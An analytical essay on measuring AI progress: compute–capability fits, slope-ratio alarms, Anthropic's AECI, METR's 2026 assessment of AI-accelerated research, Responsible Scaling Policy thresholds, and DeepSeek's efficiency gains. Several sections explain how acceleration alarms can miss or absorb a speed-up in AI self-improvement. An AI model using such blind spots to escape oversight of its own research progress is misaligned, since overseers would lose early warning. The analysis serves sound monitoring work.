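The 2025 paper behind the ECI avoids some of this confusion. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability C to its training compute F:

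C = k·log F + b

The logarithm is natural, k is the effect of compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The values of k and b were estimated in separate steps.

1. To find k, they compared models that used the same data and methods but different amounts of compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Ten times more compute therefore adds about 0.39 to capability on the paper's original scale.
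2. To find b, they subtracted k·log F from each model's capability. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. They left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs and so benefit from compute that doesn't appear in their own total.

The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Estimates of this factor from the three Llama generations range from 1 to 50 when their confidence intervals are included.

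### From residual to alarm

Suppose a model comes out a year after another, uses the same training compute and scores 0.50 higher. Compute explains none of the gain and the efficiency trend explains 0.30, which leaves a residual of 0.20. Gaining 0.20 from compute alone would take e^(0.20/0.168), or about 3.3, times as much compute, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 2.5 times.

The table repeats the calculation with k and the efficiency trend from each Llama generation.

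| Source of k | k | Efficiency trend per year | Residual | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | **3.3×** |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **3.0×** |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **3.3×** |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.3× |

The alarm disappears at the lowest value of k. If compute explains less of the past growth in capability, efficiency must explain more, so the expected yearly gain from efficiency rises from 0.30 to 0.40. An analyst who lowered k to 0.12 but kept the efficiency gain at 0.30 would get the opposite result, a residual worth 5.3 times more compute.

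Even for a single value of k, the trend is very uncertain. For Llama 2, the trend's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.47 a year. The residual is equivalent to 9.5 times more compute at the lower end and 1.2 times more at the upper end.

The choice of k matters much less when compute grows at its usual pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If the second model had used five times as much compute as the first, every row of the table would predict a gain of between 0.57 and 0.59. The predictions are close because every row has to fit the same history. They differ when compute stalls or jumps, which matters because this alarm is supposed to detect capability that rises while compute stays flat.

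Ordinary variation between models is another problem. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted the scores of 809 models on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, to their compute, release period and developer. Even after accounting for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile among the ten main developers used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If the logarithms of these differences follow a bell curve, about one model in five beats its prediction by a factor of 3.3 or more, and a threshold of two standard deviations would be a factor of about 18. An index built from dozens of benchmarks should have less scatter, but a single model that beats its prediction by a factor of 3.3 is still weak evidence.

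Undisclosed compute could also explain the whole residual, if the second developer used 3.3 times more than outsiders believed.

### When efficiency depends on scale

The equation with a single k assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues said they lacked the data to test this assumption in detail. Gundlach and colleagues tested it experimentally on models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

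Most of the improvements tested, such as better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), cut the compute needed by less than half and seemed to work equally well at every scale. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

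The two designs were the same in both comparisons, so nobody had discovered anything new. But a baseline that assumes a constant saving would count the change from 7.9 to 29 as a 3.7-fold improvement in algorithms, which would be enough to set off the alarm in the example. Conversely, if compute stopped growing, the residuals could turn negative even if researchers were finding ideas as fast as before.

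The team estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012 by extrapolating to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the switch to Transformers and the better balance between parameters and data. The measured rate of progress also depended on the architecture used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, seemed to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stayed constant at twofold.

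Readers have good reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. Epoch AI points out that the experimental results had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It also notes that capability had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. If so, a halt in compute growth might redirect research towards methods that work at a fixed scale, and the old relation between compute and capability would predict later progress poorly.

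### Newer estimates

Recent estimates of the efficiency trend differ by more than a factor of 30, partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, rather than the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. Small experiments like these miss any gains that appear only at large scale.

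At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. That minimum is useful for measuring how quickly smaller developers can follow the leaders, but it is a poor baseline for models that set records. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years, while compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

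*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates algorithmic progress from the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The result is close to the 2024 estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating such agreement as confirmation, because making models cheaper to run and making them cheaper to train are different kinds of progress.

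With k at 0.168, the gain of 0.50 in the example corresponds to using 19.6 times as much compute. The last column divides this factor by each estimate of the yearly trend to give the unexplained part. The comparison is rough because k should be re-estimated along with the trend.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Unexplained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | **12.5×** |
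| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | **9.3×** |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | **6.9×** |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Price of running models | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | **6.1×** |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Record-setting models | 6× (1–50×) | **3.3×** |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× (2–50×) | 2.0× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 0.3–1.2× |

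Of the seven estimates, only the first five would set off the alarm. Under the fastest estimate, the new model is less capable than expected. The sixfold estimate is the most suitable for an alarm based on record-setting models, because it comes from such models and uses the same capability scale. But its range is so wide that an analyst should report the residual under several baselines.

### How a baseline can absorb an acceleration

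If AI speeds up AI research, it should improve algorithms and data, which would make b rise faster. The baseline subtracts the usual rise in b, so whether the alarm works depends on which period defines "usual".

Suppose the analyst sets each year's expected rise to the average of the previous three years, and the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 0.15. After years of rising by 0.30, b starts to rise by 0.60 a year. The residual is 0.30 in the first year, 0.20 in the second, 0.10 in the third and zero in the fourth. The alarm stops after two years, although progress is still twice as fast as before.

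A gradual change may never trigger the alarm. If the yearly rise in b starts at 0.30 and grows by 0.05 each year, it doubles in six years. But the three-year average rises too, so the residual levels off at 0.10.

Something similar may already have happened to the published estimates. Moving from the 2024 estimate of roughly 3 times a year to Epoch AI's best guess of 10 raises the expected yearly gain by a factor of 3.3, as much as the entire residual in the original example. Part of that increase reflects broader coverage, since the newer figure includes training after pretraining. But Ho also thought progress might have sped up in recent years. To the extent that it did, treating the higher figure as normal would hide the acceleration.

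An analyst can guard against this by freezing one baseline at a date before the suspected change and updating another as new models appear. A sudden jump would show up against both baselines, while a slow acceleration would widen the gap between them. The frozen baseline will go out of date as training methods change, so the analyst would still have to determine whether a widening gap reflects faster research or a new way of using compute that the old equation leaves out.

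## Testing an index for acceleration: Epoch's method and Anthropic's 2026 results

An analyst who doesn't trust the available compute figures can still look for faster progress in a capability index alone. If the index has risen in a straight line for years and then climbs more steeply, the change can be measured by the slope ratio, which is the recent growth rate divided by the earlier one. Calculating this ratio requires no estimate of compute or algorithmic efficiency, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

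### The slope-ratio test

Ho and colleagues built a test of this kind on the capability scores behind the ECI. They use only models that set a record on release and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, τ:

C(t) = a + s₁t, up to time τ

C(t) = a + s₁τ + s₂(t − τ), after time τ

C is capability, and s₁ and s₂ are the slopes before and after the break. The fit estimates the slopes and the breakpoint together. The alarm sounds if s₂/s₁ exceeds a chosen threshold.

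Estimating the breakpoint means nobody has to guess in advance when progress might speed up. But a search through many dates will often find one after which random variation looks like a bend. The slope after a recent break is also very uncertain. If record-setting models arrive at a steady pace and their scores have independent errors, the standard error of that slope is eight times as large after three months as after a year.

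The team tested the method on artificial data. They invented histories in which capabilities began improving faster on a known date while benchmark difficulty rose steadily, and generated benchmark scores from them. They gave the method only the scores, so it first had to reconstruct the capabilities. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model accelerated.

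Noise affected the detection delay far more than anything else. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, and the test detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. This is probably because a bend of any size takes a few new models to show up.

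The test often raises false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it raised one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and record length. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed. Even if the test caught every real doubling, an alarm would raise that chance to only 23%. The figure would be 44% at the lowest false alarm rate and 17% at the highest. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They suggest that methods designed for repeated testing of incoming data might do better.

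### The break of April 2024

On real data, the test found a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95. This was below the threshold of 2, so it didn't trigger the alarm.

A threshold of 1.9 would have given the opposite answer, and the data give no reason to choose one over the other. A threshold of 2 would also miss about half of true doublings if the estimated ratio is as likely to be too low as too high. A lower threshold would catch doublings more reliably but would produce even more false alarms.

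Other evidence suggests that the change was real. METR had found that the doubling time of its time horizons may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. Ho and colleagues also found that extending the old trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Every record-setting model after that date was a reasoning model.

The first reasoning model came out five months after the estimated break. The fitting method may explain this gap, because it uses two lines that have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a one-off gain, the best fit may bend before they arrive.

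In April 2026 Epoch AI repeated the investigation with a method that allows for jumps. It compared eight curves on each of four capability measures. The curves included a single straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than measuring how well a curve fits past data, because a flexible curve can improve that fit by following noise, which doesn't help it predict new data.

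On the three measures that showed acceleration, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. To check that more frequent releases weren't just making progress appear to accelerate, it also filled in daily values between record-setting models and reached the same conclusion.

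Ho and colleagues ran their test in late 2025, about a year and a half after the break. Their result shows that the break was eventually visible in the data, but not how soon an observer in 2024 could have been confident of it.

### Anthropic's index in 2026

Anthropic applies a slope-ratio test to the AECI and reports the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Unlike the ECI, the AECI includes internal benchmarks that outsiders can't run, and Anthropic can use it to score models it hasn't released. Anthropic's trend also usually covers only its own models, so a bend in it shows that Anthropic has sped up relative to its own past, but not necessarily that the industry has.

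The index first bent sharply upward in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated a slope ratio of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the breakpoint. The range is wide because a single model produced the bend. A line fitted to Anthropic's record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had a slope of about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. The table shows the effect of starting a new line on the old trend at various dates and drawing it straight to Mythos Preview's score.

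| Assumed break | New slope, in points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before Mythos Preview | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months before | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 months before | 36.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 weeks before | about 60 | 4.4 |

This simple calculation ignores the other recent models but comes close to reproducing Anthropic's range. A later assumed break makes the new line steeper, because the same 5.8 points must fit into less time. Only one model is above the trend, which isn't enough to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a one-off jump of about five months' progress.

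Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing the bend to AI. One was that the productivity gain its staff reported was too small to double the pace.

The next release seemed to support this caution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. If Mythos Preview had already been speeding up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 might have scored higher, although it followed so soon that there was little time for any such effect. Opus 4.7 did not affect the official slope ratio, because the test uses only models that set records and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. This rule keeps weak releases from lowering the trend, but it also discards evidence that a jump may not last.

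Later models made it harder to argue for a one-off jump. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), traces the estimates through the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put it at about 1.7, and scores for unreleased models then raised the estimate to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos brought a single step up and left the pace unchanged, but the scores for unreleased models rule that out.

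### METR's assessment

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's assessment of 5 November 2026, the most thorough attempt so far to explain a bend in an index. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

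METR estimated that the AECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Combining this with its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

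When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide to real capability. It matters which explanation is right, because a ratio of 1.4 would hardly count as an alarm.

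None of these numbers identifies a cause, so METR needed Anthropic's data on compute, headcount and AI use to look for one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

A rough calculation shows why insiders could be confident about this. Using Ho and colleagues' central estimates, fivefold growth in training compute adds about 0.27 a year to capability, and better algorithms and data add about 0.30. If only compute growth sped up, it would have to reach about 100-fold a year for capability to rise 1.9 times as fast. The values of k from the three Llama generations give a range from about 70-fold to over 400-fold. These figures are for the whole industry rather than Anthropic, but growth that fast would be obvious to anyone with access to the company's records. Outsiders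 would find it harder to rule out a smaller contribution from compute.

The result is a divergence in the strict sense, because capability grew faster than compute would predict. The likely causes are therefore better algorithms and data, whether people or AI produced them, or more reasoning time.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

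### Redactions

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted something and whether important findings depended on the missing information. METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

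The AECI scores are public enough for readers to redraw the chart and argue about the slope. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether AI caused the acceleration.

METR's staff also couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, Lorica notes. The scores that raised the ratio to 1.9 therefore rest on data from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the company invited METR while preparing to go public. It is hard to say which way that would bias the data, because rapid progress attracts investors but also alarms regulators.

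### Other explanations for the bend

The most serious challenge to METR's attribution comes from public data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that was still running when METR's assessment appeared, breaks the ordinary ECI down by developer and shows that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration that year. They sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and their pace seems to have been roughly constant before and after the change.

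Each company's line bent once. If AI-driven research had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, one might expect Anthropic's line to have bent twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's bend to AI doing research, because the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

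This would also explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since their earlier break would already have raised the baseline. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now. The evidence for that estimate is mostly redacted, so public data can't settle the disagreement.

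A further bend would be strong evidence of AI-driven research, but a straight line would be harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that once research speeds up, the easy discoveries run out sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. If so, a steady doubled pace could reflect either growing help from AI or a one-time change in training methods. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

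Mythos also belongs to a larger and more expensive model family than Opus, so a line drawn through both families mixes a change in size with a change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways, using Claude to make the graphs. A one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay's best guess was that the pace had recently reached about double the old rate, but had been nearer 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026.

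These fits can't prove that a jump occurred, because they use only a few models, some of which may not be independent. Two of the unreleased models share a date with a public model and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points away from it. dprkay took them to be different versions of the same model. If so, the chart has fewer independent observations than points, and the confidence interval may be too narrow.

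Hiring is another possible explanation. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, and the earlier slope already includes that growth, so only an unusual increase in hiring could change the slope.

### Staff surveys

If AI is speeding up research, researchers should notice. Anthropic has therefore surveyed its staff, but the results have been poor evidence.

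In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its case relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined. METR's original review (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse range of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, a noticeable error with so few people. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers, and measures that would detect changes earlier.

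The review also found that Anthropic's argument focused mainly on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could replace researchers. An alarm set for full automation would go off too late to warn of that speedup.

In the later survey, staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, but it is unclear what that number means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who finishes one kind of task four times faster might still report a fourfold gain, even if that task takes up only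 a small part of the week.

By autumn, informal reports from Anthropic's staff had risen to about twelvefold, according to Cotra. Cotra's argument can also be used to check whether such reports are consistent with the AECI. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms and data, but only the algorithms and data depend directly on researchers. Improving them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, quadrupling labour alone doubles the rate at which algorithms improve. The table combines this rule with estimates that compute contributes 0.27 a year and algorithms and data contribute 0.30.

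| Productivity gain | Where the figure comes from | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Greenblatt's estimate, spring 2026 | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 4× | Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| 7.4× | Gain needed for a slope ratio of 1.9 | 2.7× | 1.9× |
| 12× | Anthropic's staff, autumn 2026 | 3.5× | 2.3× |

The autumn reports are higher than the AECI requires, but not far higher. Cotra thinks the gain needed by now is closer to tenfold, because discoveries take more effort as the easy ones run out. The rough agreement between the reports and the AECI is only modest support, because the table's assumptions are very simple, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a different weight for experimental compute would change every row.

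Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is well above that range, so either AI has sped up research much more than a well-informed sceptic expected, or something else explains part of the bend.

### Code output and research led by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. AI can write long code as easily as short code, so a line may represent less work than it used to.

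Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for researchers' overall productivity. The overall gain must be smaller because coding is only part of their job, but under several standard economic models, coding agents alone still made researchers more than twice as productive. This result assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. Under the assumptions in the table, even a doubling of productivity would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.2, far less than the AECI shows.

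The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of speed. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated half of its new code, and Anthropic described Claude's share as a large majority. A company could reach either level without finishing its research any sooner if its staff spent the time saved on checking the code or waiting for experiments.

Anthropic has since started to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate bears more directly on acceleration than a count of lines of code does, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own models, and they measure Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be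 larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the parts it leads weren't what slowed research down.

The trend may be more informative than the level. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast rests on about half a year of self-rated data, so it deserves little confidence, but later readings can quickly confirm or refute it.

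### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, turns some of this evidence into an alarm rule. Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Models meet the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress if two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
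2. The speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

This combines the two kinds of alarm. An index can test the first condition, but testing the second requires comparing indicators. A larger training run could push the AECI past the line without meeting the second condition.

The first condition depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In Ho and colleagues' data, doubling the growth rate from before April 2024 gives about 0.70 units a year, which the frontier had almost reached by 2025. Doubling the faster rate that followed gives about 1.38. The phrase "fastest sustained rate" suggests using the higher threshold, provided that AI wasn't already contributing much when the faster growth began.

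METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. The second condition is also ambiguous. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra pace, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would be below the threshold. But if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of the whole speed-up, 80% is easily enough.

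Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of 2 overall.

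Brinsa also reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times from one leading indicator. METR thought "about two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to have any practical meaning, yet under the policy that difference determines whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

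That uncertainty is consistent with METR's conclusion, in a separate review, that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that, based on METR's assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In share-sale documents filed the same week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

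## Efficiency surprises: DeepSeek, reasoning models and GPT-5

METR had access to Anthropic's data, so it could rule out faster growth in compute as the cause of the company's acceleration. Outsiders usually have to rely on published figures and estimates, and since late 2024 several models have been more capable than one would have predicted from those figures.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, an AI developer affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. On standard benchmarks, V3 was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

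Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). V3 therefore needed about 11 times fewer chip hours. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, five months account for a factor of 2.1 and leave a factor of 5.2 unexplained. A tenfold yearly fall would still leave 4.2. Both exceed the 2.5-fold alarm threshold used earlier, but given the scatter Mertens and colleagues measured, about one model in eight beats its prediction by a factor of at least 5.2.

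Two outside estimates make it unlikely that DeepSeek understated its compute, as many people suspected it had. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated from these figures that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in 55 days at 23% of their theoretical speed, which is so low that Epoch AI wondered why the run had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general cost formulas and got about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

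The saving was real, since Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and this accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip hours. V3 could match it with so few active parameters because of a better mixture-of-experts design, more efficient attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another) and probably better data. DeepSeek had published the attention method six months earlier.

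Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading US companies in efficiency. If so, an alarm based on public models would have detected real progress, but late, because those companies had already made similar gains without publishing them.

### Was V3 on trend?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that V3's cost was roughly what anyone should have expected.

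1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were up to a year older than V3, so an equally good model should now cost a third or a quarter as much.
3. V3 was somewhat worse, by an amount worth about a factor of 2 in training cost.
4. V3 could therefore cost up to eight times less than those models and still be on trend.

Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, eight times V3's reported cost. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei compares V3 with US models 7 to 10 months older, and at fourfold a year that lowers the break-even cost to between $25 million and $35 million. Outsiders can't tell whether Sonnet cost more or less than the break-even amount.

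Amodei also had reasons to play V3 down, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay defended US export controls on chips. Even so, Sonnet is a fairer comparison than Llama for judging whether the frontier had moved, and comparing V3 with Sonnet removes most of the surprise.

### The price of one run

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run and, as the company said at the time, excludes earlier research and experiments. Many commentators compared it with the billions that US companies spend in total. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly 900 times as much, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training run cost $20–50 million, it was only 4 to 9 times as expensive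 as DeepSeek's.

The same analysis put the share at 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share fell within the range of these three companies, the research compute behind V3 would have cost $25–58 million, including the final run. DeepSeek's hardware cost far more to buy. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion.

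On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which adds reinforcement learning for reasoning to V3. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which did better on 6 of the 11 benchmarks DeepSeek reported for both. R1 cost users $2.19 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, but Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin. Price is a poor measure of compute when one seller charges much closer to cost than the other.

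Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains that investors took the low training cost to mean weaker demand for chips. The cost figures for V3 had already been public for a month. Cheaper training did not reduce demand. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Amodei had called the fall baffling, because companies that find a cheaper way to train usually spend the saving on a better model.

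### Distillation and the later tests

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also hides compute. DeepSeek openly trained V3 partly on outputs from one of its own R1-series models. It listed only $10,000 for all of V3's post-training (everything after pretraining), while a later paper put R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000. V3's headline cost evidently excludes the cost of training the R1-series model.

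DeepSeek may also have trained on its rivals' outputs, but this is disputed. Its researchers said R1's success did not depend on doing so, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed nearly all of the exchanges to MiniMax and Moonshot, so the accusation explains little about V3 or R1.

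The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined R1 and two later DeepSeek models in September 2025. It found that the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and that one US model cost 35% less to use, on average, for similar performance. The results show that R1's price advantage was short-lived. They don't show that R1 was overrated in January, because the US models included GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1.

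CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring is more worrying for anyone who relies on developers' own scores. V4 was about two months behind the US frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on a set that CAISI (2026) had fixed in advance, which included some private benchmarks. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that six-month difference corresponds to a factor of 2.4 in compute. The choice of benchmarks could therefore nearly set off a 2.5-fold alarm without any change in efficiency.

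### Reasoning models

The compute used to train the best models had been growing slowly when OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Capability has grown faster since o1, with the ECI frontier rising 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI.

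The old scaling laws still held for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025 and used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend predicted.

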